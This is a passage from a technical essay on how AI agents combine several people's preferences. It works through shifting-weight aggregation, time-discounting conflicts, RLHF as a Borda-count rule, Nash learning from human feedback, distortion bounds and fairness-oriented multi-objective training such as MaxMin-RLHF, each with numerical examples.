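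In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between two people. For each of them, no cake is worth 0, half a cake 20 and a whole cake 30. The cake will look either red or green to the robot's sensors. Ann gives red a probability of 0.9 and Ben gives it 0.1. Suppose they start with weights of 0.5 each. If the robot sees red, Ann's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Ben's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling:

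| Robot's choice after seeing red | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Ann | 30 | 0 | 27 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Whole cake to Ben | 0 | 30 | 3 |

The robot gives Ann the whole cake unless it sees green, in which case it gives the whole cake to Ben. Before it looks, each of them is 90% sure of winning and so has an expected utility of 27. No fixed weights can achieve this. If neither weight is as much as twice the other, the robot splits the cake every time, which gives each person 20. If one weight is more than twice the other, the person with the larger weight always gets everything. If one weight is exactly twice the other, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving all of it to the favoured person, so the other person can't expect more than 20.

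The bet looks less attractive to an outsider, because whatever the robot sees, Ann and Ben get only 30 units between them if one of them takes the whole cake, compared with 40 if they share it. Their agreement to bet is another case of spurious unanimity, and an agent that averaged their beliefs and utilities would split the cake. The right policy depends on the agent's authority. If Ann and Ben own the robot and understand the bet, nobody else has an obvious right to forbid it. A trustee who knows that at least one of them must be badly wrong has good reason to split the cake.

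The loser may also object afterwards. Once the robot has seen red, Ben would gain 20 units by persuading it to share. Like the loser of a coin toss, he has nothing left to gain from the agreement. He can also complain that he accepted it because of a mistake about sensors, which has no bearing on how much he likes cake. If Ann predicts three such observations correctly, each with the same probabilities, the weights reach 729 to 1, and the robot will virtually ignore Ben in later decisions, even ones that have nothing to do with colours. So when beliefs differ, a weighted-sum agent depends on its members' ability to bind themselves, just as an agent that follows a fair rule does.

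Critch accepts that the result is counterintuitive but argues that the parties must agree to shifting weights or pass up a deal that both prefer. This assumes that they have already learned all they can from each other. If Ben thought Ann had tested the sensors, he should change his mind instead of betting. The parties may also misreport their beliefs to win influence. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy is fair, since a machine that gives Ann all the weight from the start is also Pareto optimal.

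The changing weights don't violate independence. Critch shows that every Pareto optimal policy is the best policy in a single imaginary decision problem. In this problem, a hidden coin toss determines both whose beliefs are correct and whose utility function counts, and the starting weights are the probabilities of the two results. The machine maximises expected utility in this problem and learns about how the coin landed from its observations, so it keeps to its plan. But it has no fixed utility function over ways to divide the cake, because it would rather give the cake to Ann after seeing red and to Ben after seeing green. Desai, Critch and Russell built a simple agent of this kind in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018).

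### Patient and impatient members

Members who agree about all the facts may still differ in patience. A common measure of patience is the discount factor, the value of a benefit one step from now as a fraction of its value today.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent with two objectives, work and play, which could equally belong to two people. A day of work adds 0.3 to the first objective, which has a discount factor of 0.9. A day of play adds 0.5 to the second, which has a discount factor of 0.5. The agent gives the objectives equal weight. On the first day, it values the next three days like this:

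| | Discount on work | Discount on play | Value of working | Value of playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Day 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Day 3 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.243 | 0.125 |

The best plan is to play on the first day and work on the other two. But if the weights are still equal on the second day, the agent faces the numbers in the first row again, so it plays, and it does the same on the third day. Valued from day 1, three days of play are worth 0.875, while the original plan was worth 1.013. With no last day, the agent plays forever and gets 1.0, although it could have had 3.2 by playing once and then working, or 3.0 by always working.

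Pitis proves that this problem is general. The theorem assumes that the members and the combined agent satisfy the four axioms and dynamic consistency, that the combined agent respects Pareto indifference, and that every member has some influence. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the agent values the future by a weighted sum of its members' values. If one member's value is multiplied by 0.9 with each step into the future and the other's by 0.5, the agent's own discount factor would have to equal both numbers for the weights to stay fixed.

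The solution is to multiply each member's weight by that member's discount factor after every step. On day 2, work then has a weight of 0.9 and play a weight of 0.5, so working beats playing by 0.27 to 0.25 and the agent keeps to its plan. The weights are 0.729 and 0.125 after three steps, a ratio of almost 6 to 1, and the ratio grows to about 357 to 1 after ten steps.

Developers who train an agent by reinforcement learning usually assume that its numerical rewards are Markovian, meaning that they depend only on the current situation and action. The combined reward for playing can't be Markovian, because playing becomes less valuable compared with working even though the agent's situation is the same every morning. Pitis shows that the agent needs to keep track of just one extra number for each member. The agent still satisfies independence when it compares plans that start from the same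 history, but no reward function that ignores history describes its preferences.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove a related theorem and draw a more pessimistic conclusion. In their example, Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8. They can each have 10 units of utility today or 15 tomorrow. Their discounted utilities add up to 20 for today and 19.5 for tomorrow, so together they choose the 10 units today. If we delay both options by a day, the totals are 13 and 13.35, and they prefer to wait for the 15. According to the theorem, any combined ranking of shared streams of consumption is inconsistent over time if the members' discount factors differ, the ranking respects unanimity, and no member is a dictator. Jackson and Yariv compare this with Mongin's theorem, with dates in place of states and discount factors in place of probabilities.

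They also asked people in a laboratory to choose on behalf of groups whose members had different discount factors. About three quarters showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that people can show this pattern without abandoning a plan. Constantine and Patience will reverse their decision only if they rank future options the same way every day. If they let their weights shift to 0.5 and 0.8 after the first day, waiting still scores higher, by 13.35 to 13. Participants in the experiment made only one-off choices, so it couldn't show whether they would have carried out a plan. Millner and Heal also cite a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues, who rejected a model with fixed weights and a single discount factor but found considerable support for one with weights that change over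 time.

### Does the impatient member have a complaint?

Millner and Heal use a story about twins to defend weights that change over time. Ada, who is impatient, and Bertha, who is patient, inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner gives each half. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her share and Bertha has saved most of hers. A planner who still gave them equal weight and looked only at the future would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Millner and Heal think most people would find this unfair.

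Ada loses influence over what remains of the fortune, but she has already enjoyed more of it. Ben fares worse after the bet on the cake, because all he received for his influence was a chance that he overestimated. Shifting weights are therefore easier to justify when members differ in patience than when they differ in belief.

The weights in a plan are harder to justify if the people who made the plan are not the ones who have to live with it. Millner and Heal imagine a country that must decide in each generation how much oil to extract. They predict that each generation will weigh its own members' opinions afresh, but they don't present this as an ideal. Pitis objects more directly that people shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' preferences, and proposes a compromise in which the weights move part of the way back to their current starting values at every step.

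Pitis tests the compromise on a version of the work and play example in which the agent gradually comes to value an occasional day off. If the weights move back by 2% at each step, the agent plays once, works for 50 days and then plays every tenth day. By the standards of the first day, this plan is worth 3.198, compared with 3.200 for the best possible plan. If the agent keeps no memory of earlier weights, it plays for the first five days and gets only 2.635. A little inconsistency therefore leaves the original planner almost as well off and gives later planners some say.

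### Telling shifting weights from a violation of independence

An outsider could easily mistake shifting weights for a violation of independence. A robot that favours Ann after one picture and Ben after another seems to have no stable preferences, as does an agent that plays on Monday and works on Tuesday. To distinguish shifting weights from a real violation, the outsider can offer the agent a coin toss between two options at a single moment, with odds that all its members accept. An agent with shifting weights maximises a weighted sum at that moment, so it never strictly prefers the toss to both options. An agent that maximises the Nash product sometimes prefers the toss, even if its members share all their beliefs and are equally patient.

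Shifting weights also make a weighted-sum agent harder to check, because an outsider needs to know the starting weights, how long the agent has been running, how patient each member is, what each member predicted and what the agent has observed. The agent needs a public history as much as an agent that follows Epstein and Segal's rule does, so the weighted sum loses much of its advantage in transparency.

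## What training on many people's comparisons aggregates

Developers teach language models what people like partly by pooling judgements from many annotators. This makes the annotators members of a combined agent, even if nobody intended to create one. Whether that agent violates the independence axiom depends on how the developers combine the judgements. The standard method produces a scoring rule that satisfies the axiom, although the trained model often answers at random. A newer method violates the axiom, sometimes without any randomness.

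### From comparisons to one reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three steps:

1. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer.
2. Developers fit a reward model, which gives each response y a score r(y). They choose the scores so that σ(r(y) − r(z)) comes as close as possible to the share of annotators who pick y over z. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns a difference in scores into a probability: equal scores give 1/2, and a large lead gives almost 1.
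3. Developers train the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting from the model they started with.

Step 2 treats disagreement as noise around a single scale of quality. If annotators really want different things, fitting the scores also decides whose wishes prevail, as a voting rule would. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that under ideal conditions this rule is the Borda count, which ranks options by their average win rate against the others.

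Suppose developers have unlimited comparisons of the responses to one prompt, with every pair compared equally often, and can give each response any score.

1. At the best-fitting scores, a small change in r(y) no longer improves the fit. This happens when the average win rate that the scores predict for y equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score.

2. The predicted average is f(r(y)), where f(t) is the average of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z. (We can count a response against itself as a tie.)

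3. The function f is the same for every response, and it rises with t. So the response with the higher Borda score also has the higher reward.

Suppose a user asks where to go on holiday, and 60% of annotators rank Amsterdam first, Bangkok second and Cardiff third. The other 40% rank Bangkok first, Cardiff second and Amsterdam third.

| | Beats Amsterdam | Beats Bangkok | Beats Cardiff | Average | Fitted reward |
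|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| Bangkok | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| Cardiff | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

Bangkok gets the highest reward, although 60% of annotators prefer Amsterdam. The fitted scores imply that only 42% do. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours options that many people find acceptable over options that a narrower majority supports.

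Amsterdam would win if Cardiff were left out of the comparisons, so the choice can depend on an option that nobody ranks first. Halpern and colleagues report that adding near-copies of a response can also change the rewards. This dependence on other options violates Nash's condition about shrinking the set of options, not the independence axiom. Many developers replace each pair's labels with the majority label before fitting the scores. The reward then ranks responses by how many pairwise majority votes they win (the Copeland rule), and Amsterdam comes first.

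### A reward that satisfies independence and overrules everyone

An agent that ranks lotteries by expected reward satisfies all four axioms, with the reward as its utility function. By Harsanyi's theorem, it respects unanimity only if its reward is a weighted sum of the annotators' utilities, which fitting the reward to their comparisons does not ensure.

Suppose the two groups of annotators have these utilities instead, and always pick the response they like better:

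| | 60% of annotators | 40% of annotators | Average utility | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 60% | 0.27 |
| Bangkok | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 0 |
| Cardiff | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 40% | −0.27 |

A lottery with a 60% chance of Amsterdam and a 40% chance of Cardiff has an expected reward of about 0.05, so it ranks above Bangkok. But both groups prefer Bangkok, which is worth 0.9 to each of them, while the lottery is worth only 0.6 to the first group and 0.4 to the second. The reward therefore violates the ex ante Pareto principle, although it satisfies independence.

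It does so because the comparisons show that everyone puts Bangkok second but not that everyone likes it almost as much as their favourite. The comparisons include some of this information if people choose less consistently. Suppose each annotator picks y over z with probability σ(5 × the difference in utility). The first group then picks Amsterdam over Bangkok only 62% of the time, because they like the two almost equally, while the second group picks Bangkok over Amsterdam 99% of the time. Overall, Bangkok beats Amsterdam in 62% of comparisons and Cardiff in 74%, and gets the highest reward.

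Real reward models have a further problem because they must score responses that nobody has compared, so they can't give each one a separate score. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Luise Ge and others showing that a reward that is a linear function of fixed features of a response can rank one response below another even if every annotator prefers the first. This violates unanimity about sure outcomes but not independence.

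### Why the trained model answers at random

Like any expected utility maximiser, a model trained on reward alone has no reason to randomise. The drift penalty gives it one. In step 3, developers look for the policy that maximises

expected reward − (1/β) × D,

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the starting model's. A larger β means a weaker penalty. The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

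Take a prompt with two responses, and suppose 60% of annotators prefer the first. The fitted rewards then differ by log 1.5, or about 0.405. If the starting model gives the two responses equally often, the odds in favour of the first become 1.5^β to 1:

| Setting | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 60% | 40% |
| β = 5 | 88% | 12% |
| No penalty | 100% | 0% |

With β = 1, the policy gives each camp's preferred response in proportion to that camp's share of the annotators, but this match depends on the even starting model. If that model gave the first response only 10% of the time, the trained policy would give it 14% of the time, although most annotators prefer it. The policy's randomness is also not evidence of a fair compromise between people, because a single annotator who picked the first response in 60% of repeated comparisons would produce exactly the same policies.

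The penalised objective does favour mixing in the formal sense. If the second response has a reward of 0 and β is 1, the 60/40 policy scores 0.22, always giving the first response scores −0.29, and always giving the second scores −0.69. If we treated the whole training objective as the model's preferences, those preferences would violate independence. However, the objective favours mixing because it rewards closeness to the starting model, whatever the annotators think is fair. Weakening the penalty distinguishes this from a concern for fairness. The RLHF policy then concentrates on one response, while an agent that maximised the Nash product would keep tossing a coin between two people with opposite wishes.

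A weak penalty causes a different problem, which researchers call preference collapse. The model gives the majority's favourite far more often than is proportionate to the majority's size, for example 88% of the time when 60% prefer it.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) identify a case in which pooled training divides influence among annotators. They assume everyone's utility is a linear function of the same features. If each annotator always answers a given question the same way and supplies the same share of the labels on every question, training has the same expected effect on everyone's welfare as following one annotator picked at random. The model still has a single set of scores, so this resemblance to a random ballot doesn't require a preference for mixing either.

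### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

A single reward can't represent Condorcet's cycle. Suppose three equal groups of annotators replace Condorcet's three voters, and A, B and C are Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. Two thirds of annotators then prefer Amsterdam to Bangkok, two thirds prefer Bangkok to Cardiff, and two thirds prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam. Each city wins half its comparisons on average, so all three get the same reward and training doesn't change the starting model.

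Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which does not use a reward model. It compares two policies by the probability that a random annotator would prefer a response drawn from one to a response drawn from the other. Training searches for a policy that no other policy beats, usually by having the model compete against versions of itself. Without a drift penalty, the result is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. Cai and Zheng (2026) note in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* that this policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy.

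In the cycle, the maximal lottery gives each city a probability of one third. Suppose a policy recommends Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff with probabilities a, b and c. Always answering "Cardiff" beats this policy if a is greater than b, because Cardiff beats Amsterdam and loses to Bangkok by the same margin. Always answering "Amsterdam" beats it if b is greater than c, and always answering "Bangkok" beats it if c is greater than a. The policy is unbeaten only if a ≤ b ≤ c ≤ a, so all three probabilities must be equal.

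This way of comparing policies violates independence. Amsterdam beats Bangkok by a margin of 1/3, since two thirds of annotators prefer it and one third don't. Now keep a share λ of each option and replace the rest with Cardiff. Four pairings can come up:

| Drawn from the Amsterdam mixture | Drawn from the Bangkok mixture | Chance | Margin for the Amsterdam mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Bangkok | λ² | 1/3 |
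| Amsterdam | Cardiff | λ(1 − λ) | −1/3 |
| Cardiff | Bangkok | λ(1 − λ) | −1/3 |
| Cardiff | Cardiff | (1 − λ)² | 0 |

The average margin is λ(3λ − 2)/3, which is negative when λ is below 2/3, so the preference reverses if less than two thirds of the original option remains. At λ = 1/2, the Bangkok mixture wins about 54% of comparisons. The reversal depends on separate draws from the two mixtures. If one coin flip determined both draws, Cardiff would be compared only with Cardiff, and Amsterdam would keep its advantage.

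Unlike Machina's mother, this agent never prefers a lottery to every one of its possible results. If it did, it would also prefer the lottery to a random draw from those results. But that draw is the lottery itself, and every lottery ties with itself. In the cycle, the one-third mixture only ties with each city. Offering a coin toss between two options would reveal the mother's violation of independence but not this agent's.

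The violation can occur without a cycle. In the first holiday example, Amsterdam beats both other cities, so the maximal lottery always recommends it. But if we mix Amsterdam and Bangkok each with Cardiff, leaving the original city with probability λ, the Amsterdam mixture's margin over the Bangkok mixture is λ(λ − 0.8), so the preference reverses when λ is below 80%. Suppose a fault makes two competing systems each answer "Cardiff" half the time, at random and independently. If one system otherwise answers "Bangkok" and the other "Amsterdam", the first wins 57.5% of comparisons, because Bangkok always beats Cardiff. As with Alice and Bob's fallback city, the better answer depends on what happens in the rest of the lottery.

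Nash learning does not protect minorities either. If 51% of annotators prefer one response to every other, the maximal lottery always gives that response. Cai and Zheng point out that showing users several samples is then pointless, because the samples would all be the same. They propose a training game with more players that keeps the answers varied. If a user can choose among k samples from the resulting policy, the policy wins at least k/(k + 1) of comparisons with any policy that gives one response, or 75% with three samples.

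### Brandl and Brandt's theorem

Comparing lotteries in this way has a principled justification. Arrow proved that a collective ranking can't satisfy all of his conditions unless it follows one member. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, show that a group can avoid this result if the options include lotteries and collective preferences may violate both independence and transitivity. They keep continuity and add two weaker conditions, a symmetry condition and convexity. Convexity implies, for example, that if two lotteries are both better than a third, any mixture of the two is also better than the third. These conditions guarantee that some lottery is at least as good as every other.

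Brandl and Brandt then look for rules that respect unanimity, treat all members alike, and compare lotteries over a set of outcomes using only members' preferences about those outcomes. If members may hold a wide enough range of preferences, two results follow:

- With at least four outcomes, such a rule exists only if every member prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give the better result when we draw once from each.
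- With at least five outcomes, there is only one such rule. It adds up the members' pairwise preferences, as Nash learning does, and its best options are the maximal lotteries.

The first result heavily restricts members' preferences. A member who ranks outcomes a, b, c and d in that order must prefer c for certain to a 40% chance of a and a 60% chance of d, however good a is. A member's own preferences can also form a cycle. This member prefers the gamble on a to a 60% chance of b and a 40% chance of d, by 0.40 to 0.36, and prefers the gamble on b to c, but prefers c to the gamble on a.

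Brandl and Brandt's theorem covers members who maximise expected utility only if each divides outcomes into two classes, good and bad. Their rule then reduces to approval voting, which satisfies independence and simply counts how many members find an outcome good. The theorem therefore doesn't show that we can combine ordinary expected utility maximisers fairly by giving up independence. Peitler and Schlag's rescaled sums keep the axioms but need information about strength of preference. Brandl and Brandt's rule is most attractive when that information is missing, as it often is in feedback training.

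Brandl and Brandt also answer the worry that an agent with cyclic preferences can be money-pumped. The pump offers the agent one option at a time, they argue, but an agent that could choose any mixture from the start would take its best one and have no reason to trade. This holds only until the lottery picks an outcome. If it picks Amsterdam, two thirds of the members would rather have Cardiff, and the agent again needs a way to commit itself to the result. The problem is small for a chatbot that gives one answer and moves on, but larger for a system that carries out a long plan and can reconsider at each step.

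### How much welfare each method can lose

Any method may choose badly if the data don't include how strongly people prefer one option to another. Researchers measure how badly with distortion, which is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the method's policy, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that the method's policy might achieve only half the average utility that was possible.

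Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person picks y over z with probability σ(η × the difference in utility). The number η measures how reliably choices follow utilities. They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^−η)/(1 − e^−η),

which is about 2.5 when η is 5 and close to η/2 when η is large.

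Their proof uses a population like this one. Let η be 5, and suppose about 2.5% of people value response x at 1 and every other response at 0. Everyone else values x at 0 and the others at 0.01. The minority care a hundred times as much, but they can't pick x more than 100% of the time, so their choices only just balance the majority's faint preference. Every response wins half its comparisons, so the data don't distinguish x from the rest, even though its average utility is about 2.5 times as high.

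Nash learning achieves this bound exactly. Its policy wins at least half of its comparisons against the policy with the highest average utility, which limits how far its own average utility can fall below that maximum. RLHF only guarantees a response with a good average win rate, which is a weaker guarantee. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) shows that the Borda count's distortion is at most twice this bound, improving on an earlier limit that grew with η².

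| Method | Distortion |
|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about η/2 |
| Nash learning | About η/2, with or without a drift limit |
| RLHF without a drift limit (Borda) | About η |
| Majority contests (Copeland) | About η |
| RLHF with a drift limit | Can grow exponentially with η |
| Following a random person's top choice | Grows with the number of responses |

The exponential case requires a mismatch between the responses that people compared and those the starting model gives. With η = 5, suppose 97.5% of people value responses a, b and c at 0.2, 0 and 1, and the other 2.5% value only b, at 1. Almost everyone likes c best, but the starting model has a vanishingly small chance of giving it, and the drift limit keeps that chance small. That leaves a, with an average utility of 0.195, and b, with 0.025. If nearly all the training comparisons involve c, the rewards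 of a and b depend on how often each beats c, which is 3.0% of the time for a and 3.1% for b. RLHF therefore favours b, even though a's average utility is almost eight times as high. Nash learning compares a and b directly and chooses a, which wins 71% of the time.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues return to this mismatch. They analyse a version of RLHF that caps the rewards, and defend RLHF as a "decent utilitarian aligner". Developers can also reduce losses by treating users differently. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the optimal guarantee to many overlapping groups. In their test on people's ratings of four coffees, their method's distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

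These results give an unexpected reason to violate independence, one unrelated to fairness. The benchmark is average utility, which is a weighted sum, so a developer who knew everyone's utilities could maximise it without violating any axiom. But when the developer has only single comparisons, the method with the best guarantee violates independence. That guarantee concerns only the worst population, and RLHF can do better on others. In the first holiday example, if the 60% like Bangkok almost as much as Amsterdam, RLHF chooses Bangkok, which has higher average utility than Amsterdam, the choice under Nash learning.

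Better data would weaken this reason. One comparison per person can't distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent between two responses from one split into two strongly opposed halves, because each response wins half the time in both. An agent that maximised the Nash product would choose by coin toss in the second case but have no preference in the first. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person can distinguish such populations. With that data, developers could directly pursue either a weighted sum or a fairer objective.

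## Systems that keep several reward signals and combine them by rule

Pooling annotators' comparisons merges their preferences before anyone has chosen a rule for combining them. Some systems instead keep a separate reward for each group, objective or reward model, and combine the rewards with an explicit rule such as a product or a minimum. With a rule like these, applying it to each result and then averaging satisfies independence, but averaging each reward first and then applying the rule violates it.

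### Two orders of calculation

Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains an agent on several rewards at once, such as a robot's speed and its energy use. An objective's return is the total reward it collects over one run. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) distinguishes two ways to score a policy with a function u of the returns R:

- Scalarised expected return, u(E[R]), averages each objective's return over all possible runs and then applies u. We can call this "average first".
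- Expected scalarised return, E[u(R)], applies u to the returns of each run and then averages. We can call this "rule first".

If u is a weighted sum, the two always agree. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, show how they come apart when u multiplies the returns. An agent chooses once between three actions:

| Choice | Expected returns | Rule first | Average first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 9 and 1 | 9 | 9 |
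| Action 2 | 4 and 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Action 3 | 1 and 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Even toss between actions 1 and 3 | 5 and 5 | 9 | 25 |

A rule-first agent takes action 2, while an average-first agent tosses a coin between actions 1 and 3, although it ranks each of them below action 2. The average-first agent therefore violates independence. It prefers action 2 to action 1, with scores of 16 and 9, but if we mix each of them half and half with action 3, it prefers the mixture containing action 1, with scores of 25 and 16.25.

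Like an ex post egalitarian, a rule-first agent maximises expected utility, as *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes. It therefore satisfies independence whatever function u is. But *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) reports that the average-first criterion is more common in the field, so developers who replace a weighted sum with a fairer rule will often create an agent that violates independence.

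Kim and colleagues apply one function F to each run, average the results, and then apply a second function G to the averages. Independence depends only on G, and holds if G ranks the averages as a weighted sum would.

### One run or many

*Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (2024) gives the usual advice on choosing between the criteria, which is to apply the rule to each run's rewards before averaging if a single run matters, and to average the rewards before applying the rule if the average over many runs matters.

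This advice suggests a defence of the average-first agent. Suppose it repeats the choice above n times, and the parties care about the product of their average returns over all n runs. If the agent tosses a coin each time to choose between actions 1 and 3, the expected product is 25 − 16/n, which is 9 for one run, 17 for two and 24.84 for a hundred. Action 2 always gives 16. So with two or more runs, even an expected utility maximiser would rather toss coins than always take action 2. Alternating between actions 1 and 3 would be better still, giving exactly 25 over any even number of runs. An observer who saw only single runs might think that this agent preferred mixing.

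The defence works if the same parties are present throughout and their gains add up, as they might for two departments that share a delivery robot. It doesn't apply to someone who uses the system once. A chatbot may serve two groups equally well on average while half the people in each group get a bad answer to their only question.

### Algorithms for each criterion

Reinforcement learning usually relies on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a situation into the next reward and the value of what follows. The *Practical Guide* notes that this split fails for rule first when u isn't linear. In Kim and colleagues' example, suppose the agent has collected returns of 2 and 0 before it chooses. The three actions now lead to totals of (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9), with products of 11, 24 and 27, so the best choice is action 3 instead of action 2.

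A rule-first agent therefore has to remember how much reward it has collected so far for each objective. Kim and colleagues add these running totals to the description of the agent's situation, and reward each step by the amount it raises u. These rewards add up to u of the final returns, so ordinary algorithms work again. However, developers who train from a fixed dataset need examples of each situation combined with the various totals that could precede it. The policy depends on history, but the agent still satisfies independence because u depends only on the final totals.

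Running totals don't solve the problem for average first, because the value of an action depends on what the policy does in other runs. Action 1 is worth taking half the time only because the agent takes action 3 the other half. The algorithm therefore has to optimise the whole policy at once, which Kim and colleagues do using the frequency with which the policy takes each action in each situation. Expected returns are linear in these frequencies, and the achievable frequencies form a convex set whose corners correspond to policies without randomness. A weighted sum always has a best policy at a corner, but a product or a minimum may have its best policy between corners, in which case the agent has to randomise or imitate randomness by alternating.

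Wojtowicz and colleagues use similar geometry for language models. They summarise a model's effects on people in an "impact vector", and each person's welfare is a linear function of that vector. Maximising a weighted sum of welfare is then a linear problem over a convex set, although welfare is not linear in the model's parameters.

Kim and colleagues tested both criteria on a simulated taxi that serves two groups of passengers in distant parts of a grid and has 50 steps per run. The rule-first taxi served both groups in every run. The average-first taxi served only one group per run, chosen at random. In a maze with three objectives, the average-first policy had higher expected returns, but its returns varied much more from run to run.

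The taxi also shows how a trained system can keep to a plan. Halfway through one run, after three trips for the first group, the rule-first taxi switched to the second group, while the average-first taxi carried on with the first. If the average-first taxi had compared what the two groups had received in that run, it would have had a reason to switch too, but training had already fixed its policy. Such a policy is resolute in McClennen's sense without needing willpower. A system that replans while it runs would lose this protection against switching.

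### Training for the Nash product or the worst-off group

Two papers from early 2024 brought average-first rules to the training of language models. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) estimate a reward function for each party from comparisons that record which party made them. They then calculate each party's expected reward under a policy and choose the policy with the highest Nash product. To guard against errors in the estimates, they score each policy by the least favourable reward functions that still fit the data.

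Zhong and colleagues' main contribution is a guarantee that the gap between the chosen policy and the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per party. This holds if the data cover the relevant responses well enough and the parties' reward functions depend on a few shared traits. Every party's data then help identify those traits, so the part of the error that comes from the number of features shrinks as parties join. The guarantee also assumes that people answer honestly, but Zhong and colleagues cite later work by Kleine Buening and others showing that parties can sometimes gain by misreporting.

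The guarantee covers only deterministic policies, which always give the same response to the same prompt. That restriction doesn't restore independence, because the method averages each party's reward over all prompts before it multiplies. Suppose two equally common prompts each offer the three results in the first table. The best deterministic policy gives (9, 1) on one prompt and (1, 9) on the other, so the prompt determines which party gets 9, as the coin did before.

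The Nash product also needs a zero point, which comparison data cannot supply because they reveal only differences in reward. Zhong and colleagues add a constant that keeps every reward positive, and acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different policy. If we add 10 to every number in the first table, action 1 scores 19 × 11 = 209 and action 2 scores 14 × 14 = 196, so their order reverses. The toss scores 225, only 8% more than action 1, whereas before it scored almost three times as much. As the constant grows, the rule behaves more like a plain sum, so the choice of constant determines how strongly the rule favors mixing.

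Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, maximise the expected reward of the worst-off group. Their method has two stages:

1. Assign each annotator to whichever of several reward models best explains that annotator's choices, refit the models, and repeat until the groups settle.
2. At each training step, find the group with the lowest expected reward and update the language model towards that group's reward.

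In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced reviews that were positive but not short, while the new method produced reviews that were both. A larger test used a model with 7 billion parameters and annotators simulated by GPT-4. When one group had ten times as many annotators as the other, a single reward model predicted the minority's choices only 42% of the time, compared with 70% when the groups were equal in size. On one pair of groups, the new method beat the original model in 57.5% of comparisons judged by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. The corresponding figures for training on a single reward were 56% and 52% with equal groups, and 55% and 45% with a ratio of ten to one.

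These tests show that the method protects minorities, but not that the resulting model prefers mixing. A single review can be both short and positive, so the model did not need to favour different groups at different times. The objective would reward mixing if no single response suited both groups.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that the method serves a minority poorly when it supplies less than about 20% of the data, because the minority's reward model is then inaccurate. They keep the same objective but learn the traits that groups share from everyone's comparisons, and report win rates up to 20% higher. They also calculate that the extra data the minimum requires, compared with an ordinary average, grows with the inverse fourth power of a measure of the distance between groups, so halving that distance takes 16 times as much extra data.

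*MPO* (2025) relates training for the worst-off group to the weighted sum. The lowest of several expected rewards equals their weighted average under the least favourable weights, so this training means maximising a weighted sum while an opponent chooses the weights to minimise it. As with the Nash deal, the final policy is also optimal for some fixed weights, but those weights depend on the available options. *Projection Optimization* (2025) extends the work of Zhong and colleagues to a wider family of fair rules and to several groups.

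Developers can also use a welfare rule to decide whose opinions to collect. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider developers who can afford human labels for only some comparisons and use an AI's guesses for the rest. Their rule gives priority to people whose preferences the AI guesses badly, and to any group the developers want to favour. With human labels for 20% of comparisons, the trained models closed 75–86% of the gap in predictive accuracy between models trained only on AI labels and models trained only on true ones. The rule affects how accuracy is distributed among people but doesn't determine how the trained model ranks lotteries.

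### Rules applied to each response

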